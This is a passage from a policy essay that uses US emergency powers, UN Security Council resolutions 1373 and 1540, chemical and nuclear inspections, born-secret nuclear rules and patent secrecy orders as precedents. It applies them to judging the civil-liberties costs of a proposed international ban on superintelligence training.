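The United States eventually moved its export controls from emergency powers to ordinary legislation. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department licensed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Congress gave the act an expiry date and then could not agree on a replacement, because exporters wanted looser rules and members worried about security wanted tighter ones. When the act lapsed in August 1994, President Clinton declared an emergency and ordered the existing rules to continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

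Congress revived the Export Administration Act in November 2000, but only until the following August. George W. Bush then declared a new emergency. The Senate passed a replacement by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September 2001, but the House never did. Emergency orders kept the American export licensing system in force for all but about nine months of the twenty-four years from 1994 to 2018.

This case weakens the argument for using expiry dates to limit a ban. The act lapsed on schedule, but the power continued under a different law. Congress had meant the deadline to force a decision, but exporters would hardly notice if members failed to agree, because the president could continue the rules without them.

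Emergency rule gave the executive more freedom from the legislature but less power to coerce. IEEPA at first allowed smaller fines than the old act, and the department's enforcement agents lost their own police powers and had to work as deputised US marshals. Officials were among those who most wanted a proper statute.

In August 2018, Congress put export controls back under statute with the Export Control Reform Act. Agamben's theory would not predict that a legislature would take back a subject after two decades of rule by decree. But the act has no expiry date, so it also made the power permanent, and the Commerce Department relied on it in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its models. The emergency also continued. Congress had kept three old sanctions provisions that still depended on IEEPA, and presidents kept renewing the 2001 declaration each August for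 years after the act took over its main purpose.

### Why Congress seldom ends an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing unnoticed. A Senate committee had found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency since 1933, and that about 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers during an emergency. The act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations and made each new declaration expire after a year unless the president renewed it. It also let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, whether or not the president agreed.

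The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress could not override executive decisions by votes that it did not send to the president for signature. Congress amended the act in 1985, and ending an emergency over the president's objection now requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every senator votes, a president needs the support of only 34 of the 100 to keep an emergency in force.

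In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over the Mexican border to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, with twelve Republican senators voting in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency expire a month later.

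The 1976 act also requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue. Congress ignored that duty for four decades. Members have little to gain from these reviews, since a vote to end an emergency over nuclear proliferation would look like a vote for proliferation, and few constituents object to freezing North Korean bank accounts. About fifty emergencies were in force in mid-2025, most of them supporting sanctions.

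Courts can limit what a president may do under an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The emergencies behind the tariffs were not at issue in the same way, and a president can still use them to impose sanctions.

### Laws that the Security Council ordered

The Security Council usually tells states what to do about a particular country. But on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money, tighten its borders and bring those involved to justice. States had ninety days to report to a new committee on what they had done. The resolution has no expiry date and does not define terrorism.

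Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, called the result an international state of emergency. In *The Migration of Anti-Constitutional Ideas* (2006) and related work, she used statutes and governments' reports to the committee to trace how states put the resolution into national law. She found that executives used it to get powers past parliaments and courts that might otherwise have resisted, and that many governments defined terrorism broadly enough to include domestic opponents. The committee pressed states to act fast. Its first chairman, the British diplomat Jeremy Greenstock, said that checking whether states respected human rights was outside its mandate. In 2003 the Council told states that their measures must comply with human rights law, but many had already passed theirs.

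The British government used Security Council resolution 1373 to bypass Parliament. A 1946 law lets ministers carry out Security Council decisions by order, without a parliamentary vote. The Treasury used it to freeze the assets of people in Britain whom it reasonably suspected of terrorism, leaving them dependent on official permission for basic spending. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the order because Parliament had never authorised such a serious interference with people's rights. Parliament restored the freezes within two weeks and passed a fuller law that December, so the Treasury kept the power to freeze assets, now with Parliament's approval.

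Scheppele gives good evidence of how governments used the resolution, but weaker evidence that it caused their laws. Many would have acted after September 2001 anyway. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 governments that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws by 2012, including Ethiopia's, whose 2009 law helped prosecutors jail journalists. A government like Ethiopia's did not need the Security Council to give it the idea, but because of the resolution it could tell foreign critics that the United Nations required such a law.

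Resolution 1540, of April 2004, applied the same method to weapons. States must outlaw any attempt by private groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export. Pakistan, India and others objected that fifteen governments were writing laws for everyone. The Council first gave the supervising committee two years, but has extended its mandate repeatedly, most recently to November 2032, more than twenty-eight years after the resolution passed.

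There is little evidence that governments have abused this second resolution, 1540, against their people. Critics usually complain that governments have done too little, especially in poorer countries without the staff to run export controls. One reason for the lack of evidence may be that the resolution defines the private groups and materials it covers, which makes it hard to use against an opposition newspaper, for example. Another may be that fewer people have looked for abuse, since a repressive government that already has a terrorism law does not need a weapons law to prosecute its opponents.

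The comparison suggests that how a law defines the offence matters more than which body demands it. MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have some of the precision of resolution 1540, because a run either exceeds that limit or does not. Its research ban looks more like resolution 1373, because officials would decide which work leads towards superintelligence. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist could interpret that very broadly.

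### What statistics across countries can show

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested more generally whether emergencies harm democracy. They compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under an emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would erode in an emergency year.

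When democracy weakens after a government declares an emergency, the emergency may not be the cause. A war or an economic collapse can lead to the declaration and also weaken democracy by itself. Researchers can adjust for wars and recessions, but they cannot easily measure a leader's intentions. In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and barred her from office. Thirteen days later her government declared an emergency, under which it jailed over 100,000 people and censored the press. She was using the emergency to escape the court's ruling, and a leader that determined might have found another way if the constitution had not included emergency powers.

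India also shows how an average can obscure individual outcomes. Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and the emergency ended. The next parliament amended the constitution to make another emergency harder to declare.

Comparing countries that have suffered a similar shock removes part of the problem. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries hit by terrorist attacks and found that governments that declared an emergency afterwards generally became more repressive. The pandemic was a shock that hit almost every country at once. Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) compared 144 countries during 2020 and found that governments that violated democratic standards did not have fewer deaths. This weakens the argument that the violations were necessary. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of emergency powers, because governments with little respect for democracy before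 the pandemic were the most likely to violate those standards.

None of these studies covers countries where emergencies were declared more or less at random, so they can't separate the effects of a declaration from the effects of whatever led countries to make one. The association is real, but how much of it is causal is unknown.

They are also of limited use for judging an enforced ban because they mostly concern emergencies over coups, unrest, terrorism or disease, in which governments send police into the streets. American emergencies over proliferation are different. A dataset that counted all such declarations would show the United States under emergency in every year since 1979, leaving no normal year for comparison.

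### Powers and bodies that did end

Some powers against proliferation have ended, including in nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left it. The treaty limited the right of inspection to thirteen years, so inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles continued.

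The American agency that ran the inspections outlasted them. By 2001 it had already become part of a larger defence agency, which also worked on other treaties. Ending the inspections also meant that nobody had a right to visit Russian sites when the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile. The United States left the treaty over the missile in 2019.

In Iraq, UN inspectors began work in 1991 with extraordinary powers to search a foreign country. The Security Council replaced their organisation with a new one in 1999. The new body's main task ended in March 2003, when its inspectors left just before the American-led invasion. They never resumed work there. Its remaining staff analysed old records and satellite pictures for four more years, until the Council voted fourteen to none in June 2007 to close it.

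Some American emergencies have ended as well. In 2000 Clinton declared one to protect a deal under which Russia turned 500 tonnes of uranium from its bombs into fuel for American power plants. The emergency stopped Russia's creditors from seizing the payments and the uranium. Obama declared it again in 2012 and ended it in 2015, after the last shipment arrived. George W. Bush ended an emergency over Libya in 2004, when its government gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. More recently, the State Department waived the last American sanctions over Syria's past chemical weapons, according to the Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The waiver helps Syria, but the sanctions law can still be used against others.

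| Power or body | Began | Position | What ended it or keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Libya | 1986 | Ended 2004 | Libya gave up its weapons programmes |
| Inspections under the missile treaty | 1988 | Ended 2001 | A date in the treaty |
| UN inspectorates for Iraq | 1991 | Ended 2007 | A Security Council vote |
| US emergency over Russian bomb uranium | 2000 | Ended 2015 | Russia had delivered the agreed amount |
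| US emergency over weapons of mass destruction | 1994 | In force until at least 14 November 2026 | A yearly notice |
| US emergency over export controls | 2001 | Outlasted the 2018 act | A yearly notice |
| Committee for resolution 1540 | 2004 | Mandate runs to 2032 | Repeated extensions |

The powers that ended were directed at a named country or a task whose completion could be measured. Libya could comply, and officials could weigh the uranium to tell when the work was done. Proliferation in general has no single government that can comply and no final shipment to stop. The missile inspections show that a fixed end date can also work when neither side can extend the power alone. An American president could extend export controls with a signature, but needed Moscow's consent to keep inspectors in Votkinsk.

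A ban on superintelligence would be a lasting general emergency, though parts of it could be temporary. MIRI expects governments to take about two years to find and move the smallest covered clusters of chips. A legislature could grant special search powers for that job alone and have them expire when it was done. But factories would still be making chips, which would give officials an obvious reason to ask for an extension.

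### Long emergencies and changed lives

How long an emergency has lasted is a poor measure of how much it affects people. Egypt was under emergency law continuously from 1981 to 2012. Police could detain people for long periods without charge, and special courts tried civilians. The American weapons emergency, declared in Executive Order 12938, has so far lasted almost exactly as long, but most Americans have never heard of the order.

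A short state of emergency can change ordinary law more than a long one. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later. In that time the police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant and confined hundreds of people to their homes, including about two dozen climate activists whom the government wanted to keep from protesting during a UN conference. When the emergency ended, parliament put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, which left the police with more power than they had in 2014.

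Of the four measures of state power, the American weapons emergency mostly increases executive freedom, because a president can freeze property and block trade without a vote. It also increases coercion of the companies and banks that must obey, and banks have to check their customers against official lists. It does not let police enter homes or censor newspapers. These powers are much narrower than what critics mean by a police state, and this has been true under five presidents from both parties.

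Such an emergency can do harm even if few people feel it. Infobae's *Estados Unidos renueva por un año la emergencia nacional* (2026) explains that a renewal adds no sanctions by itself, but keeps the existing ones legal and lets the president impose more when he chooses. The article is about the emergency over Nicaragua, which Trump also renewed in November 2026, but the weapons emergency works the same way. Its effect on ordinary life depends on whom the president lists, and the order of 2005 lets him list Americans as well as foreigners.

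## What weapons inspections have done to citizens' rights

Weapons inspections bring officials onto private property, which the emergency over weapons of mass destruction rarely does. Critics expect inspections to spread from a few dangerous sites to private life. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of that prediction because foreign inspectors have been visiting ordinary factories under it for almost thirty years.

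### Inside a chemical plant

Suppose a British company uses fifteen tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient in printing inks that can also be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that have some commercial use but could also be used to make weapons. Each year the company reports what it has handled to the UK National Authority, a government office, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can inspect anyone who uses more than ten tonnes. It selects sites by risk and by the time since the last visit, and inspectors are likely to visit a British Schedule 2 site every three or four years.

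The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) tells managers what to expect from an inspection. They get at least 48 hours' notice, or five days if their plant makes common organic chemicals. Two to four inspectors fly in, and British officials check their passports and equipment at the airport, then stay with them throughout. The officials are usually two civil servants and a scientist from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, so the British government sees as much of the plant as the inspectors do.

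After a briefing of at most three hours, the inspectors may visit control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, disused buildings and the first-aid room, and question staff. They check three years of records to see whether the amount of thiodiglycol that came in matches the amount that left in products and waste. The inspection can take up to 96 hours. If the inspectors want a sample, the company's employees take it while the inspectors watch.

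A company can protect its trade secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see without stopping them from doing their job. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers, clear papers from desks or let inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random. The UK National Authority advises companies to do this sparingly, since routine use looks suspicious. Before the team leaves, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. The company also reads the draft report and can suggest changes.

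The owner cannot keep the inspectors out. In Britain a minister can authorise the entry without a judge's approval, and a company that denies sufficient access or keeps poor records can be prosecuted. But the law makes it a crime to disclose information obtained this way without authority. Inspectors often find small errors in a declaration, but very rarely anything they cannot resolve. An inspection means a demanding few days for the managers, but nobody searches their homes or reads their private messages.

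### How far the inspections reach

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The American Chemical Society put the number of declared industrial sites at more than 5,000 in 2014. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year but cut this to 200 for 2024 and 2025. If the number of sites has not changed much, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years at that rate, though they visit riskier sites much more often. The UK government asks for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

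More British companies file chemical declarations than in 1998, but inspectors do not visit more of them. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the number of organisations declaring large-scale production of common organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. Since 2004, however, Britain has also collected figures on smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, with no lower limit, and 253 organisations filed them in 2025. Inspectors came five times that year, and only three of those visits were to industrial plants.

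The OPCW was created to deal with chemical weapons, but its other work has spread further from that purpose. OPCW (2026) describes draft "Know Your Customer" guidelines that would help shopkeepers, wholesalers and other sellers avoid supplying criminals with materials such as ingredients for explosives or drugs. The guidelines are advisory and aimed at small firms and poorer states.

By October 2025, according to the OPCW, no state had used the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest power, the challenge inspection. It can reach undeclared sites on 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. For years the United States accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting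 a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It asked the OPCW to identify who had used riot control agents in Ukraine, which is a different procedure from a challenge inspection.

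Governments may hesitate to request searches of suspected sites for fear that a failed search would embarrass them or that the accused would demand one in return. The good record on citizens' rights comes from routine visits to places that owners had declared. No court has had to decide what foreign inspectors may do at a site whose owner is under suspicion.

Narrow inspections intrude less on citizens partly because they depend on governments to say where to look, so they can miss what a government hides, as they did in Syria. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, more than 1,300 tonnes of agents. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained access to more sites, documents and experts. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reported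 that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its programme undeclared. The new government has been more cooperative, but when inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders in January 2026, they learned that someone had removed them a month earlier.

### What an American owner can refuse

American law gives owners more protection than British law. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, officials must first ask for consent, which an owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one if officials show that the site must report under the convention, that the OPCW chose it properly, and that the visit meets certain other conditions. Officials don't have to suspect the owner of anything. For most plants, the law allows one routine inspection a year. It also caps the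 national total at 20 a year for the two least sensitive kinds of plant, those making Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals.

Officials need a criminal search warrant to carry out a challenge inspection without consent, so they must show probable cause that a crime has occurred. A foreign government's accusation might not be enough. The convention allows for this by letting a state consider its constitutional limits on searches when it decides how much access to give.

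The law also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies each team, but the U.S. Code bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining it. This stops regulators from using a weapons inspection to look for unrelated offences. Samples may not go to a laboratory outside the United States, which protects trade secrets but prevents foreign laboratories from checking American results.

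The US president may deny a request to inspect any facility if he decides that the inspection could threaten national security. Congress does not vote on the decision, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such right. Facility owners do not have this power either, though a chemical company can make the government go to court. The American law therefore adds little surveillance of citizens, but it lets the executive decide when the country will honour the treaty. If other governments claimed the same freedom, inspections would soon be of little use.

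### A chemical weapons charge for a domestic quarrel

The criminal laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires can apply to people whom no inspector would visit. According to the OPCW, 131 of the convention's 193 members have reported laws covering all the basic requirements. The American law defines a chemical weapon to include almost any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose.

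Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes how Bond repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the friend's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

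Bond argued that the law did not cover her act because it was not warlike, and that if it did, Congress had taken over a matter that the Constitution leaves to the states. The appeals court rejected both arguments. According to Case Briefs Co's *Bond v. United States*, the court did admit that on the government's reading, every "kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" might hold a chemical weapon.

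The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond on 2 June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the justices, held that the law did not reach a simple local assault. Under a broader reading, he pointed out, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He wrote that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over the states' ordinary police work unless it clearly said so.

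The Congressional Digest's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the parties debated whether a treaty can give Congress power over local crime that it would otherwise lack. The Court had suggested that a treaty can in *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds. Roberts left the question open by reading the statute narrowly. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the statute plainly covered Bond and was therefore unconstitutional. If Congress passed a law against AI training that expressly covered purely local conduct, the Court could no longer avoid the question this way.

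Both sides can cite Bond v. United States. Prosecutors used a treaty crime to charge a woman whose husband had been unfaithful, though the convention did not require them to. But the Supreme Court stopped them, and Chief Justice Roberts noted that prosecutors had not otherwise used the law for such local crimes. The ruling came almost seven years after the charge, and it depended on a defendant willing to go to the Supreme Court twice, because she first had to win the right to make her constitutional argument, which she did in 2011.

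### Accounting for nuclear material

Few people could break the nuclear rules with anything they keep at home. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, in use since the early 1970s, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by counting fuel rods and weighing containers. They also leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, so they pressed for limits. In routine inspections, inspectors go only to agreed points in a plant.

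Nuclear inspections worked for plants that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that about 140 states have brought into force. Under the protocol, a state must also report on uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can demand access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

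The expansion of verification is the critics' best evidence in the history of safeguards. Verification began narrowly and now reaches engineering firms and university laboratories that have never owned any uranium. But it grew because governments negotiated and accepted a new protocol, whereas presidents widened the American emergency orders alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits about 1,300 facilities and other locations, most of which already held licences and answered to nuclear regulators. When the United States adopted the protocol, Congress again let owners insist on a warrant.

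The protocol also provides for managed access, which limits what inspectors can see in order to protect commercial secrets and keep knowledge useful for bombs from spreading. Brazil, which has not joined the protocol, reached a similar compromise with inspectors. In 2004 it hid the enrichment machines at its Resende plant behind screens to keep anyone from copying the design. After months of argument, inspectors agreed to view the pipes and valves around the machines, which let them check how much uranium went in and came out.

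As with chemical weapons, inspectors have rarely used their strongest powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but has done so only twice. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government had fallen. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The fear of a plutonium economy

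In the 1970s civil libertarians worried less about inspectors than about the guards that plutonium would need. Governments expected uranium to run short, so they planned to reprocess used reactor fuel (dissolve it to extract the plutonium) and burn the plutonium in a new generation of reactors. Tonnes of plutonium would have travelled by road and rail each year.

In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), an article on American law in a Harvard law journal, Russell Ayres expected the authorities to vet workers and watch them on the job. To prevent theft they would gather intelligence on political groups, and after a theft they would search whole districts without ordinary warrants. Ayres thought judges would probably approve these measures because the danger would be real. A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers reached a similar view in *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976).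 It found existing security measures tolerable but feared that a large plutonium industry would need secret surveillance of employees and members of the public. The writer Robert Jungk went furthest in *The Nuclear State* (1977), predicting that the technology itself would produce an authoritarian government, since the plutonium would remain whatever later parliaments decided.

Jungk could point to a West German case. Around New Year 1976, the domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the country's plutonium reactor programme, and planted a microphone because it suspected him of links to terrorists. He lost his job, and the suspicion proved groundless. *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, and the affair contributed to the interior minister's resignation the next year. Germany never started the reactor Traube had worked on.

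If plutonium itself forced governments to take such measures, countries that reprocessed it should have far harsher security than countries that did not.

| Country | Civil reprocessing | Checks on workers | Armed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Large scale, until 2022 | Security vetting | A special armed police force |
| France | Large scale, continuing | Official background checks | Gendarmes at power stations |
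| Japan | Small plant from 1977; large plant long delayed | No national vetting scheme until the 2010s | Armed police since the early 2000s |
| United States | None since 1972 | Criminal-record and psychological checks | Private armed guards |
| West Germany | Small plant, 1971 to 1990 | Official reliability checks | Private armed guards |

The strictness of a country's nuclear security depends only loosely on whether it uses plutonium. Japan handled plutonium for decades without the vetting that Ayres thought unavoidable, although American officials considered Japanese security lax. The United States gave up civil reprocessing but still vets nuclear workers and uses armed guards, because terrorists could also attack an ordinary reactor. Governments almost everywhere tightened protection after September 2001, whether or not they reprocessed spent fuel.

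Britain comes closest to the prediction. In 1976 Parliament gave the Atomic Energy Authority's own constables wider powers to carry guns and to protect nuclear material in transit. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which replaced them in 2005, has about 1,500 officers, most of them armed in a country where police usually are not. Its ordinary powers extend five kilometres beyond a nuclear site. The Energy Act 2023 allowed it to protect other places for national security, with a minister's consent. Britain has stopped reprocessing, but it still has about 140 tonnes of plutonium and has kept the force. The force's survival and its new tasks both fit Higgs's account, although most British people never meet its officers.

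Ayres and Flowers were therefore right about guards and vetting and, so far, wrong about mass surveillance. Their larger forecast was never fully tested, because high costs and cheap uranium prevented a plutonium economy from developing. Flowers worked with official projections of about 104 gigawatts of British nuclear power by 2000, nearly a third of it from plutonium reactors. In 2000 Britain had about an eighth of that total, and it had closed its last plutonium reactor six years earlier. A plutonium economy might have been as oppressive as Jungk feared.

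### From factories to computers

Past inspections of large, fixed and declared facilities give little cause for concern about citizens' rights. The owners have lawyers, the neighbours know where the facilities are, and inspectors can ask about materials without learning much about people. A data centre with thousands of AI chips has most of these features. As long as dangerous AI training needs such a data centre, defenders of a ban can reasonably expect inspections that ordinary citizens hardly notice.

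Chemical inspections are a weaker guide to what AI inspectors would examine. Inspectors can weigh thiodiglycol, but a computation leaves no material to weigh, and the same chips can train a banned model or forecast the weather. American law keeps chemical inspectors away from research and personnel data, but MIRI's draft would have AI inspectors read developers' code and interview their researchers. Power meters and devices attached to the chips might replace some of this scrutiny, if engineers could make them reliable enough for rival governments to trust.

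Hidden clusters of AI chips would be harder still to search. In the United States, a warrant to inspect a chemical plant is easy to get because the owner has to report the plant under the convention, so the government already knows where it is. Someone who hides forty chips in a warehouse has not reported them, so police would need evidence of a crime, or a new law that let them search with less evidence. MIRI's draft would also rely on challenge inspections, which chemical inspectors have never carried out.

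Chemical limits also threaten civil liberties less than computing limits would, because they can stay fixed. Making a tonne of mustard gas takes as much thiodiglycol today as it did when the convention began, so governments have never had to lower the ten-tonne limit to catch smaller users. The training limits in MIRI's draft would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

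## What secrecy and export controls have done to research and speech

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips and training runs. Critics say a ban on knowledge reaches further than a ban on objects, because officials can count machines but can control an idea only by controlling the people who might think of it or pass it on. Since the 1940s the United States has tried to control knowledge about nuclear weapons, encryption and dangerous germs, mostly under its own laws and without a treaty requiring it.

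### Ideas that are secret from the start

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government ordered it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law would treat limits on AI, describes how Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld papers so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Probably the most important paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got their own measurement of graphite wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This self-censorship worked because few people understood the subject and most of those outside Germany agreed about the danger.

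Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. According to Arvin Quist's history *Security Classification of Information* (2002), the act continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls and applied them to a category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on atomic weapons, on producing the material for them and on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it.

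Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without public money or access to secret papers, may not freely share it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium developed by Silex, a private Australian company.

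No treaty required this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 24 years after the act, and it promises members the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses. The 1954 version of the act, which Mark and Scher quote, barred most exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. Congress used secrecy as a substitute for international control. This supports defenders of a ban, since the strictest American rule on knowledge dates from a time when governments had failed to agree on a ban. But the rule stayed in force after most of the world had accepted nuclear inspections.

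### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has ruled directly on whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used interviews and published sources to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* sent his article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

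American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Progressive* argued that Morland's information was already public and that other countries could find it too. The government answered that scattered public facts could become dangerous when combined. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, it called the idea of born-classified information "not so surprising", because the 1946 act had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. This reason was weaker by 1979, because Congress had long before opened nuclear energy to private companies.

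In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and many scientists. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get it sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical and no specific statute forbade their publication. Above all, he relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", because a nuclear war, unlike a dictatorship or a bad law, cannot be reversed. To his knowledge, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

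Almost any restriction could pass such a test if the danger were large enough. Warren compared the worst results of two possible mistakes, but he said little about how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone could use the same reasoning to justify banning a lecture on training methods, however little the lecture added to the danger.

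The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). Warren refused. In September, while an appeals court was considering the case, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that explained much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

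No higher court has therefore decided whether the government may restrict a private person's own ideas about nuclear weapons, and Warren's ruling does not bind other courts. No one has shown that Morland's article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb. Prosecutors seldom test the law, partly because a trial might force them to reveal more secrets, as Mark and Scher explain. The rule can still deter people who cannot afford to fight the government in court.

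### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private inventors, but only if they apply for a patent. According to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the commissioner must order secrecy whenever the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security. Orders range from restricting exports to forbidding all disclosure. An inventor who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation, though it may be small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a case that the US Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

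The latest official counts, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, run to the end of fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

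New orders rose almost eightfold in four years, but only 76 of the 674 in the table (11 per cent) were imposed on inventors without government support. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the programme, gives unofficial figures for 2025 of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought that such orders might violate the First Amendment's free-speech protections, but knew of no inventor who had challenged one on that ground. The Federation also notes that the current criteria are secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether agencies are applying them more broadly. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on hiding patents to protect economic security as well, but it did not adopt the idea.

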